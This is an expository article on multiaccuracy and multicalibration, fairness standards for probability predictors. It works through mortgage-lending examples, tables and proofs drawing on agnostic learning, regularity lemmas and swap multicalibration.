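# Multicalibration and multiaccuracy: what they guarantee across overlapping groups, and why a violated group can be hard to find

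## Predictors, calibration and learning against a benchmark class

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two standards for algorithms that predict probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will repay a loan. Both require predictions to be right on average within every group in a large collection of groups that may overlap. Multicalibration is stricter because it requires this separately at each predicted value. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a safeguard against discrimination that an algorithm adds while it learns, as distinct from biases already in its data. Computer scientists have since used both standards outside fairness, in learning theory and in the study of computational hardness.

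### A lender and its predictions

Consider a lender that handles mortgage applications. Each applicant is an individual $x$, in practice a record of income, employment, address and so on. Some years later there is an outcome $y$, equal to 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A predictor is a function $p$ that gives each individual a number $p(x)$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that $y = 1$. The true probability is

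$$p^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x],$$

the chance of repayment given everything the lender can see. That last condition matters. If the record held only a postcode, $p^*$ would be the repayment rate of the postcode, however much its residents differed from one another.

Nobody observes $p^*$. The lender learns $p$ from labelled examples, which are past borrowers together with their outcomes, and each outcome is a single toss of a coin with bias $p^*(x)$. So it is hard to say even how good a given predictor is. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, start from the usual measure, squared error, which splits into two parts:

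$$\mathbb{E}[(y - p(x))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(p(x) - p^*(x))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y - p^*(x))^2].$$

The first part comes from the predictor and the second from chance, but the lender sees only the sum. Suppose the predictor outputs 0.5 for everyone and the lender measures a squared error of 0.25. Every borrower may have had an even chance of repaying, in which case the predictor is perfect. But the error would also be 0.25 if half of them were certain to repay and half certain to default, in a pattern that the lender's model was too simple to pick up.

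### Right on average, and right at each value

A more modest demand is that the predictions come out right over a group. Let $S$ be a group of borrowers, say the residents of one district. The predictor is accurate on average over $S$, with permitted error $\varepsilon$, if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[p(x) - p^*(x) \mid x \in S]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Since $y$ averages out to $p^*$, the lender can check this on labelled examples by comparing the average prediction in $S$ with the share of $S$ that repaid. It is a weak test. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a case where every member of $S$ has a true probability of one half, and the predictor assigns 1 to half of them and 0 to the rest. With 200 borrowers it looks like this:

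| Borrowers | Predicted probability | Number | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of $S$ | 1 | 100 | 50 |
| Second half of $S$ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| All of $S$ | 0.5 on average | 200 | 100 |

The averages match exactly, yet the predictor has invented a difference between two sets of people who are alike.

Calibration rules this out by checking each predicted value on its own. The individuals who receive the value $v$ form a level set of the predictor, and $p$ is calibrated on $S$ if, among the members of $S$ in that level set, a share $v$ has the outcome:

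$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v,\ x \in S] = v \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that } p \text{ takes on } S.$$

The predictor in the first table fails badly, since only half of the people it marked as certain repaid. Here is one that passes, for another district of 200 borrowers:

| Predicted probability | Number | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

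Real predictors are never calibrated exactly, and there are several ways to measure or limit the error. A common measure is the expected calibration error. It takes the gap between each predicted value $v$ and the share of people given that prediction who have the outcome, and averages it over the people in the group. Kanade (2026) points out in *Agnostic Learning, Multicalibration, and Omniprediction* that this error is never smaller than the gap between the group's average prediction and its overall share with the outcome, so a nearly calibrated predictor is also nearly accurate on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require the gap to be at most $\varepsilon$ at every predicted value, after excluding at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the group.

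Each level set has to contain enough people. If every borrower receives a different prediction, each level set holds one person, and we can't judge a prediction of 0.4137 from a single yes or no. To avoid this, we divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width $\lambda$ and treat everyone whose prediction falls in the same interval as one level set. With $\lambda = 0.1$, there are ten intervals.

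### What calibration on a few large groups leaves open

If the lender had given all 200 borrowers in the second district the value 0.6, this predictor would also be perfectly calibrated on the district, because 120 of them, or 60 percent, repaid. But half of the residents had a 90 percent chance of repaying, and if the lender approves loans only above 0.7, it will refuse all of them. Giving every member of a group the group's average always ensures calibration on that group, but it fails to distinguish the qualified members from the rest.

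A learning algorithm can assign the same low number to everybody in a disadvantaged community without malice on the lender's part. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe how this can happen when the algorithm is tuned to the lender's returns and so fitted mainly to the richer parts of the population, where there is more to gain.

Calibrated scores can also be used to discriminate deliberately. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. A bank that wants to avoid minority applicants can base its risk scores on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If majority and minority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy people who live in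 risky areas. According to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), an outsider cannot detect this from the scores and outcomes alone, and would also need to see the information the bank left out.

A score can be miscalibrated even on broad groups if nobody checks its calibration on them. Corbett-Davies and Goel plot outcomes in Broward County, Florida, against COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five.

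### Groups that a simple computation can pick out

We can check more groups, but requiring accuracy on every large group is too strong. Suppose a predictor is accurate on average, within $\varepsilon$, on every set that contains at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. Consider the individuals whose true probability $p^*$ it underestimates by more than $\varepsilon$. The average error on this set exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the set must contain less than a share $\gamma$ of the population. The same holds for the overestimates. The predictor is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $p^*$ for all but a share $2\gamma$ of the population. This argument uses only average accuracy, not calibration. When $p^*$ can be any function, no small sample could yield such a predictor, because most individuals never appear in the sample and the outcomes of those who do carry no information about the rest.

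After the outcomes are in, anyone can point to a set of borrowers who did better than predicted. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ask how to tell whether the algorithm failed to detect these people's promise or they were merely lucky. They hold the predictor responsible for every set that someone could have identified efficiently from the data beforehand.

A group is computationally identifiable if a computation of bounded size can decide from an individual's record whether they belong to it. The simplest such groups are defined by short conjunctions, such as "self-employed, and under 30, and renting, and no earlier default." Groups can also be defined by a small decision tree, which sorts people by a few yes-or-no questions, or by a halfspace, which contains everyone whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold.

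Such collections are large but far smaller than the collection of all subsets. With 100 yes-or-no attributes, there are about 63 million conjunctions of four conditions, and 27 bits are enough to name any one of them. Naming an arbitrary subset of a population takes about one bit per person. Limiting the groups this way removes the need to learn $p^*$. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if the groups are not too small, some multicalibrated predictor is only moderately more complex than the membership tests, however complicated $p^*$ is.

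Suppose the residents of the second district with a 90 percent chance of repaying are those with a steady income. "Lives in the district and has a steady income" is a conjunction of two conditions. Once that group is in the collection, the flat prediction of 0.6 fails, because 90 percent of the group repaid. The guarantee covers only groups that are in the collection and that the data can identify. If the lender never recorded income, no test could identify these people. Even a rich collection can allow predictions that differ considerably from $p^*$. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), a multicalibrated predictor may in general still be a much coarsened version of $p^*$, although some families of groups rule that out.

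### Groups as functions, and learning without assumptions

A group can be written as a function $c$, with $c(x) = 1$ for members and $c(x) = 0$ for everyone else. A collection of groups is then a class $C$ of functions, and each $c$ in $C$ is a test of the predictor. Tests may also take real values, which act as weights or degrees of membership.

Learning theorists usually prefer $-1$ and $1$ to 0 and 1, which means replacing $c$ with $2c - 1$ and $y$ with $2y - 1$. Groups and outcomes are 0/1 below, except where correlations come in. The choice hardly matters. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, show that if the average of $c(x)(y - p(x))$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value for every test $c$, and the whole population is one of the groups, then the average with $2c - 1$ in place of $c$ is at most $3\varepsilon$ in absolute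 value. Doubling $c$ contributes at most $2\varepsilon$, and subtracting 1 contributes at most another $\varepsilon$.

The correlation of a rule $c$ with the labels is

$$\mathrm{cor}(c) = \mathbb{E}[c(x)(2y - 1)].$$

The correlation of a rule with values $\pm 1$ equals 1 minus twice its error rate. Coin-flipping has correlation 0, and a rule that is right 60 percent of the time has correlation 0.2.

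How well should a learning algorithm do? In the older theory the labels came from some unknown rule in a known class, and the task was to approximate that rule. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, dropped this assumption. "Agnostic" refers to the designer, who no longer claims to know that nature follows a simple rule. Without a true rule to aim at, the algorithm needs some other yardstick, and Kearns and colleagues use a benchmark class, which they call the touchstone class. An agnostic learner for $C$ is an algorithm that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and however the labels arise, returns with high probability a rule $h$ satisfying

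$$\mathrm{cor}(h) \ge \max_{c \in C} \mathrm{cor}(c) - \varepsilon.$$

If the best rule in $C$ has correlation 0.1, the definition requires a correlation of only roughly 0.1. *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* (2009) covers the distribution-specific version, in which the distribution of the individuals $x$ is fixed and known in advance, and only the labels are arbitrary.

Weak agnostic learning is a looser problem, and it is the one that matters most for multicalibration. For $\rho \ge \tau > 0$, a $(\rho, \tau)$-weak agnostic learner for $C$ is an algorithm that, whenever some $c$ in $C$ has correlation above $\rho$ with the labels, returns with high probability a rule $h$ with correlation above $\tau$. Take $\rho = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$. If some rule in the class is right more than 55 percent of the time, the learner must, with high probability, return a rule that is right more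 than 50.5 percent of the time. If no rule in the class is that good, it may return anything, so the user tests $h$ on fresh examples to see whether it meets the threshold. The task gets harder as $\rho$ shrinks, because weaker correlations then count, and also as $\tau$ grows. Other papers state the guarantee in error rates, which changes the two parameters by a factor of 2, and *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) compares several further variants.

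The rule $h$ need not belong to $C$. A learner is proper if it always returns a member of the class, and improper if it may return any function with values between $-1$ and $1$. Kearns and colleagues separated the benchmark class from the class of permitted answers because allowing more answers can make a learning problem easier without changing the benchmark. In the lending example, however, someone who searches the conjunctions for a mistreated group may get back a complicated weighting of all the applicants, which correlates with the predictor's errors but doesn't identify a group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that such an $h$ is still good enough to correct the predictor.

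### Oracles and reductions

Many theoretical results about these problems are reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an algorithm that solves A using a subroutine assumed to solve B. The subroutine is an oracle, meaning that the analysis counts how often the algorithm calls it but ignores how it works.

In agnostic boosting, an example set out in Kanade's notes, A is agnostic learning and B is weak agnostic learning. The algorithm keeps a running score for each individual, whose sign is its current guess at the label. In each round it relabels the examples at random, keeping the label where the current guess is wrong and making it close to a coin flip where the guess is confidently right. This emphasizes what remains to be learned. The algorithm then calls the weak learner on the relabelled examples and either adds the returned rule to the score with a small weight or, if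 it helps more, reduces the score's overconfidence. After a number of rounds proportional to $1/\min(\varepsilon^2, \tau^2)$, the final guesses have a correlation within $\rho + \varepsilon$ of the best in $C$. A weak learner that works for arbitrarily small $\rho$ therefore gives a full agnostic learner. Only the labels change between rounds, not the distribution of $x$, so a weak learner that works for that one distribution is enough.

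If a reduction from A to B makes few calls to a solver for B, then an efficient algorithm for B gives one for A. So if A has no efficient algorithm, neither does B. To show that finding a mistreated group is hard, one must therefore use a group-finder to solve a problem already believed to be hard. The reverse reduction, which uses a solver for the hard problem to find groups, would not show this.

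The two problems are equivalent because each reduces to the other. As *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) explains, this usually means that an efficient algorithm for either problem can be turned into an efficient algorithm for the other, with an overhead polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Equivalence doesn't establish whether both are easy or both are hard, but the evidence mostly suggests that agnostic learning is hard. How a reduction may use its oracle also matters. Some reductions transform a single answer, while others, such as boosting, make many queries, each depending on the answers so far. Casacuberta and colleagues found a case in which repeated queries achieve what no transformation of a single answer can.

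## Multiaccuracy: correct averages on every group in a class

Multiaccuracy asks a predictor to be accurate on average over every group in a class at once. Formally, a predictor $p$ is multiaccurate for a class $C$ of tests, with permitted error $\varepsilon$, if

$$\max_{c \in C} \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The expectation is over the whole population, and the test $c$ determines whose errors count. If $c$ is the indicator of a group, people outside the group contribute nothing, and an overestimate for one member can cancel an underestimate for another. As with a single group, replacing $y$ with $p^*(x)$ leaves the expectation unchanged.

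### The permitted error depends on the size of the group

For a group $S$ with membership test $c$,

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)(y - p(x))] = \Pr[x \in S] \cdot \mathbb{E}[y - p(x) \mid x \in S].$$

Dividing by the group's share of the population shows that the group's own average may be off by as much as $\varepsilon / \Pr[x \in S]$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this gives:

| Share of the population | Permitted error on the group's average |
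|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 (no constraint) |

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit the average error within each group to the same level $\alpha$, and consider only groups with a share of at least $\gamma$. Taking $\varepsilon = \alpha\gamma$ in the definition above guarantees this. To be within 0.02 on every group with at least 5 percent of applicants, the lender needs $\varepsilon = 0.001$.

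The guarantee also extends to weighted sums of tests. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* that if the absolute values of the weights add up to $B \ge 1$, the error on the sum is at most $B\varepsilon$. For example, if $C$ contains the renters and the renters under 30, the error on renters aged 30 and over is at most $2\varepsilon$, because that group is the first minus the second. But if $C$ contains the renters and the under-30s but not their intersection, the guarantee may constrain the error on young renters very little.

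### What the tests cannot see

Here are 400 borrowers in four equal cells:

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, renting | 100 | 70 | 0.55 |
| Under 30, owning | 100 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 30 or over, renting | 100 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 30 or over, owning | 100 | 90 | 0.75 |

Let $C$ consist of five groups: everyone, the two age groups, the renters and the owners. The average prediction for the under-30s is 0.60, which matches their repayment rate of 120 out of 200. The average prediction also equals the repayment rate in the other four groups, so the predictor is multiaccurate with $\varepsilon = 0$. Yet young renters receive the lowest prediction of the four cells, while repaying more often than two of the others. A lender who approves only applicants with predictions above 0.6 would reject young renters.

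The geometry explains how this can happen. Functions on the population can be treated as vectors with inner product $\langle f, g \rangle = \mathbb{E}[f(x)g(x)]$, and two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Multiaccuracy with $\varepsilon = 0$ means that the error $p^* - p$ is orthogonal to every test in $C$, and therefore to the span of $C$, the set of all weighted sums of tests. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta and colleagues) splits $p^*$ and $p$ each into a projection onto the span and a part orthogonal to it. Because $p^* - p$ has no part inside the span, the two projections are equal. The orthogonal parts may differ in any way that keeps $p$ between 0 and 1.

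In the table, a function that is constant on each cell is a list of four numbers. The five tests span only three dimensions, which leaves one free direction, the pattern $(+1, -1, -1, +1)$. The exactly multiaccurate predictors of this kind are therefore

$$(0.55 + t,\;\; 0.65 - t,\;\; 0.65 - t,\;\; 0.75 + t), \qquad -0.35 \le t \le 0.25.$$

Setting $t = 0.15$ gives the true repayment rates. The predictor with $t = -0.35$ also passes every test, but it gives young renters a repayment probability of 0.20 and gives a probability of 1 in the two cells where half defaulted. Adding the young renters to $C$ fixes $t$ at 0.15, so only the true rates pass.

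When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the projections agree only approximately. Small errors on individual tests can add up on a function that needs large weights or very many tests, which is why the $B\varepsilon$ bound grows with $B$.

### Regression on the tests is enough

The first predictor in the table, with $t = 0$, is what ordinary least-squares regression produces. Let $h(x) = \sum_c w_c\, c(x)$, and choose the weights to minimize the average of $(y_i - h(x_i))^2$ over $n$ training examples. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, so

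$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i)\,\bigl(y_i - h(x_i)\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

That is multiaccuracy on the training data with $\varepsilon = 0$. Logistic regression leads to the same equation. It predicts $p(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-h(x)})$ and minimizes the average of $\log(1 + e^{h(x)}) - y\,h(x)$, whose derivative with respect to $h(x)$ is $p(x) - y$. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $w_c$ is the average of $c(x)(p(x) - y)$, which is also zero at the minimum. On the table above, logistic regression gives 0.547, 0.653, 0.653 and 0.747, a slightly different point on the same line.

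Gopalan and colleagues prove this for generalized linear models, the family that includes both methods, and allow for a penalty on large weights. If we add $\varepsilon \sum_c |w_c|$ to the logistic loss, the slope of the penalty in each weight lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. At the minimum, the average of $c(x)(y - p(x))$ balances that slope, so its absolute value is at most $\varepsilon$, the strength of the penalty.

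Unlike logistic regression, least squares can produce values of $h(x)$ below 0 or above 1. Clipping $h(x)$ to $[0,1]$ lowers the squared error but can destroy multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues suggest fitting a new regression to the remaining errors, clipping again, and repeating. Each step lowers the squared error, and the process converges to a multiaccurate predictor that stays in range.

Casacuberta and colleagues see this ease as the main argument for multiaccuracy. They rank it lowest of three tiers, below calibrated multiaccuracy (which adds calibration on the population as a whole) and multicalibration. The equations hold on the training data, but they carry over to new applicants only with enough examples. Regression also needs one weight per test, or 63 million weights for the conjunctions of four conditions on 100 attributes. The correction algorithm described later avoids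 this by adding a test only when it finds that test violated.

### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

Multiaccuracy can also be stated in terms of how well simulated outcomes imitate real ones. For each individual $x$, we draw a simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$ that is 1 with probability $p(x)$ and 0 otherwise. This gives two versions of the population with the same records, one with the real outcomes $y$ and one with the simulated outcomes $\tilde{y}$. A distinguisher is a function $A(x, y)$ that maps a record and an outcome to a number between 0 and 1. Its advantage is the gap between its averages on the real and simulated data.

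Since an outcome is either 0 or 1, we can write

$$A(x, y) = A(x, 0) + y\,\bigl[A(x, 1) - A(x, 0)\bigr].$$

The first term is the same in both versions and cancels. The simulated outcome $\tilde{y}$ has average $p(x)$ given $x$, so what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}[A(x, y)] - \mathbb{E}[A(x, \tilde{y})] = \mathbb{E}[c_A(x)(y - p(x))], \qquad c_A(x) = A(x, 1) - A(x, 0).$$

The advantage of $A$ is therefore the multiaccuracy error on the test $c_A$. Conversely, the membership test $c$ of a group gives the distinguisher $c(x)\,y$, which equals 1 exactly when the person is a member and repaid. So $p$ is multiaccurate for $C$ if and only if no distinguisher with $c_A$ in $C$ has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. In the table of 400 borrowers, the distinguisher "under 30, renting, and repaid" picks out 70 people in the real data and 55 on average in the simulated data. Its advantage is $15/400 = 0.0375$,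 but its test is not among the five in $C$.

These distinguishers take the record and the outcome as input, but not the prediction $p(x)$. If they also take the prediction, the corresponding guarantee is multicalibration. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turns the imitation reading into a definition. It requires the pairs $(c(x), \tilde{y})$ and $(c(x), y)$ to be statistically close, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$ between the two. The definition also covers outcomes with more than two possible values. When $c$ is a 0/1 test, the definition constrains non-members as well as members, which makes little difference if $C$ contains the complement of each of its groups.

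### A simple multiaccurate predictor always exists

The true probability $p^*$ is multiaccurate for every class, but it may be too complicated to learn or even write down. Years before the work on fairness, complexity theorists showed that a much simpler function can also be multiaccurate for a given class. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, asked when a simple function can replace an arbitrary one without a given class of tests detecting the difference. Their condition is the same as multiaccuracy, as *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) points out.

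Their regularity lemma holds for every $p^*$, every class $C$ of tests with values between $-1$ and $1$, and every $\varepsilon > 0$. In the notation used here, it states that some predictor of the form

$$p(x) = \mathrm{clip}\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{k} \pm c_i(x)\Bigr), \qquad c_i \in C,$$

is multiaccurate for $C$ with error $\varepsilon$, where $k$ is at most about $1/\varepsilon^2$ and clipping replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, 10,000 tests are enough. The bound does not depend on the size of the population, the number of tests in $C$ or the complexity of $p^*$.

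Trevisan and colleagues give two proofs. The first builds the sum one test at a time, and the correction algorithm developed from it. The second gives a weaker bound, roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$, but shows why a simple predictor has to exist. It uses a game in which one player chooses a simple predictor and the other chooses a test, or its negative, that correlates with the predictor's errors. By the min-max theorem, either some mixture of simple predictors does well against every test, or some mixture of tests detects errors in every simple predictor.

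To rule out the second case, suppose such a mixture of tests exists. An average of a modest number of tests approximates it well, and rounding that average to a few values divides the population into a few blocks. Now predict the block's average of $p^*$ for everyone in a block. This predictor is simple, and the rounded mixture can't detect its errors, because the rounded mixture is constant on each block and the errors within a block sum to zero. So the first case must hold, and averaging a few predictors drawn from the good mixture gives a single simple predictor.

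The name comes from graph theory. Let each $x$ be a pair of vertices in a network, let $p^*(x)$ be 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, and let each test mark the pairs that run between two given sets of vertices. The lemma then yields a simple weighted network in which the total weight between any two sets is close to the number of edges between them in the original, which is the weak regularity lemma of Frieze and Kannan.

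However, the simple predictor need not be close to $p^*$. Suppose each borrower's outcome was fixed in advance by a coin flip, so that $p^*$ is 0 or 1 with no discernible pattern. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is then multiaccurate for any class that is not too rich, even though every prediction is off by 1/2. As Trevisan and colleagues describe it, the lemma guarantees that the tests cannot separate the people whom $p$ overestimates from those whom it underestimates.

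The predictor also cannot, in general, be simpler than the tests. Complexity here means circuit size, the number of basic logical gates needed to compute a function. Trevisan and colleagues construct a target that almost no circuit of size $s$ correlates with, although a moderately larger circuit computes it exactly. That larger circuit can serve as a test, and every predictor of size $s$ fails it. Dwork and colleagues derive a related lower bound from results in cryptography and conclude that no small predictor could satisfy all tests of polynomial size. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) avoids such bounds by letting the permitted size of the tests depend on the target. For every target there is then a predictor, a randomized circuit of polynomial size, that passes tests polynomially larger than itself, as long as the permitted advantage is a fixed constant.

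### Random certainty passes

Suppose every applicant has a true probability of 1/2, and the predictor flips a coin for each one to output 1 or 0. The earlier example showed that such predictions can be right on average over one group. They are also very close to right on average over a huge number of groups at once.

If a test $c$ is fixed before the coins are flipped, then in a population of $N$ people, $\mathbb{E}[c(x)(p^*(x) - p(x))]$ is an average of $N$ independent terms, each equal to $c(x)/2$ or $-c(x)/2$ with equal chance. Its typical size is at most $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, or 0.0005 for a million applicants. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far such averages are from zero, the probability that at least one test in $C$ has an error above $\varepsilon$ is at most $2|C|\,e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. For all 63 million conjunctions and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, that is less than one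 in a trillion. Adding millions more groups of the same kind would make almost no difference.

Yet every prediction is as far from the true probability as it could be. The squared error is 0.5, twice what the lender would get by predicting 1/2 for everyone.

The group of people who received the prediction 1 would reveal the predictor's error. Only half of them repay, so the error on this group is 0.25 even after weighting by its share of the population. But its membership depends on the coin flips, and no short conjunction of attributes describes it. Dwork and colleagues use the smallest case of this kind to separate the two standards. Their population has two individuals, the class has one group, which contains both, and the predictor assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other. Its multiaccuracy error is zero. A distinguisher given both the prediction and the outcome has an advantage of 1/2, because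 the simulated outcome always agrees with the prediction and the real one agrees only half the time.

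## Multicalibration: correct at each predicted value within every group

Multicalibration compares the average prediction with the average outcome separately at each predicted value, rather than over a whole group. For every group in $C$, we make this comparison among the members who received 0.1, then among those who received 0.2, and so on. The coin-flip predictor would fail these tests.

### Two forms of the definition

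The original definition, by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, covers groups that hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. A predictor $p$ is multicalibrated on $C$, with permitted error $\varepsilon$, if we can set aside at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the members of each group $S$ in $C$ so that the remaining members $S'$ satisfy

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid p(x) = v,\ x \in S'] - v\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every value } v \text{ that } p \text{ takes on } S'.$$

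Most later papers use a sum over the predicted values instead:

$$\max_{c \in C} \sum_v \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x) = v\}\,(y - v)]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}\{p(x) = v\}$ is 1 for individuals whose predicted value is $v$ and 0 for everyone else. If we moved the absolute value outside the sum, errors at different predicted values could cancel, and the condition would reduce to multiaccuracy. If $C$ contained only the whole population, we would have ordinary calibration.

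There is another way to read the sum. The absolute value of a number is the number times its sign, so for a given test $c$ the sum equals the largest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,s(p(x))\,(y - p(x))]$$

over all functions $s$ that attach $+1$ or $-1$ to each predicted value. Multicalibration is therefore multiaccuracy for a larger class, whose tests combine a group with a sign that depends on the prediction. For the coin-flip predictor, take everyone as the group, with a minus sign at the prediction 1 and a plus sign at 0. The error is 0.5.

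The two definitions are closely related. When $c$ marks a group $S$, the sum is the group's share of the population times the expected calibration error on $S$. If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $S$ holds 10 percent of borrowers, the calibration error on $S$ is at most 0.01. At least 90 percent of $S$ must then have predictions that are right to within 0.1, because otherwise the average error would exceed 0.01. $S$ therefore meets the original definition with a permitted error of 0.1, the cube root of 0.001. Dwork and colleagues prove a general version of this conversion, in both directions, for classes that contain the complement of each of their groups.

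### Calibrated overall and accurate on average, but not multicalibrated

Let $S$ and $T$ be two districts with 200 borrowers each, which together make up the population:

| District | Predicted probability | Number | Repaid | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| $S$ | 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| $T$ | 0.3 | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| $T$ | 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |

Of the 200 people who received a prediction of 0.3, 60 repaid, and of the 200 who received 0.7, 140 did, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the population. It is also multiaccurate, because the average prediction in each district is 0.5 and half the people in each district repaid. It therefore satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy, which is enough for several of the uses described later.

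Yet every prediction is off by 0.1 within its district. The predictions differ too little among people in $S$ and too much among people in $T$. In the sum form, the error for either district is $0.25 \cdot 0.1 + 0.25 \cdot 0.1 = 0.05$. A lender with a cutoff of 0.75 refuses the better half of $S$, even though 80 percent of them would repay. With a cutoff of 0.35, it refuses the weaker half of $T$, even though their true repayment rate of 0.4 is above the cutoff.

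Here the predictor is easy to repair by predicting 0.2 and 0.8 in $S$, and 0.4 and 0.6 in $T$. But as Okoroafor (2026) points out in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, recalibrating group by group fails once groups overlap or become too numerous to list. Someone who belongs to two groups would need two corrections, and the second can undo the first.

### Slack for small groups and rare values

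If 25 borrowers each have an even chance of repaying, the share who repay will typically differ from one half by about 0.1, so even the true probabilities would look wrong by that much. For 2,500 such borrowers, the typical difference is 0.01. The original definition therefore sets a minimum group size $\gamma$. The same problem occurs in large groups when only a few members receive a particular prediction, but we can exclude those members as part of the share $\varepsilon$ that we may set aside.

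The grid of width $\lambda$ makes this workable. It has about $1/\lambda$ intervals, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ignore any that hold less than a share $\varepsilon\lambda$ of the group, so the ignored intervals together hold less than a share $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = \lambda = 0.1$, the cutoff is 1 percent of the group. For a group that makes up 5 percent of 100,000 borrowers, or 5,000 people, the cutoff is 50 people.

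Rounding the predictions in each interval to a single value moves each prediction by at most $\lambda$, which raises the permitted error to $\varepsilon + \lambda$. A finer grid lets the predictor make more distinctions but requires more data and computing time. According to *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), all earlier algorithms worked across level sets in this way. Its method fits an ensemble of decision trees without a grid.

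How the slack is defined also matters. If we required only that each term of the sum be at most $\varepsilon$, a predictor could spread the population over 1,000 slightly different values, with 0.1 percent of people at each. No term could then exceed 0.001, however bad the predictions were. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by measuring the error relative to the number of people who share the prediction, while the sum form does so by adding the errors over all values.

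Small groups get less protection under either form, as they do under multiaccuracy. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) criticizes a related standard, which compares acceptance rates across subgroups, for failing to protect minorities, and the same criticism applies here. Some of this weaker protection is unavoidable with a given dataset, but collecting more examples from a small group would allow a lower threshold $\gamma$, so the choice of $\gamma$ depends partly on whose data are considered worth collecting.

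### A different test at each value

In the definitions so far, we fix a group and then add up its errors over all predicted values. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, reverse the order. A predictor is swap multicalibrated if

$$\sum_v \max_{c \in C} \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[c(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{p(x) = v\}\,(y - v)]\,\bigr| \le \varepsilon,$$

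so that we may pick the worst group separately at each value. The name comes from online learning, where "swap regret" measures how much a forecaster would have gained by replacing each of its predictions with some other choice.

An example adapted from Dwork and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 10,000 borrowers receive predictions of 0.01, 0.02, and so on up to 1, with 100 borrowers at each value. Of those who received $k/100$, exactly $k$ repay, and a test $c_k$ marks these $k$ people. Each test can detect errors at only one predicted value. The largest error comes from $c_{50}$, which marks 50 people whose predictions are too low by 0.5, and it equals $25/10{,}000 = 0.0025$. The swap version adds up the errors at all 100 values and gives 0.167.

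Under ordinary multicalibration, a predictor can fail some group at nearly every value it outputs. Dwork and colleagues, who independently proposed a closely related "strict" version, consider this clearly undesirable in a certificate of fairness. For any one group, ordinary multicalibration with error $\varepsilon$ ensures that at most a share $\varepsilon/\beta$ of the population receives a value at which that group's error, averaged over everyone with that value, is $\beta$ or more. But these may be different people for each group. The swap version gives the same bound for all groups together. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, at least 90 percent of people receive a value at which every group in $C$ has an error below 0.1.

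In practice the gap is easy to close by rounding. If we merge the predictions into $1/\lambda$ intervals, the worst group in each interval contributes at most $\varepsilon$, because that group's errors over all values add up to no more than $\varepsilon$. Rounding itself adds at most $\lambda$, for a total swap error of at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda} + \lambda.$$

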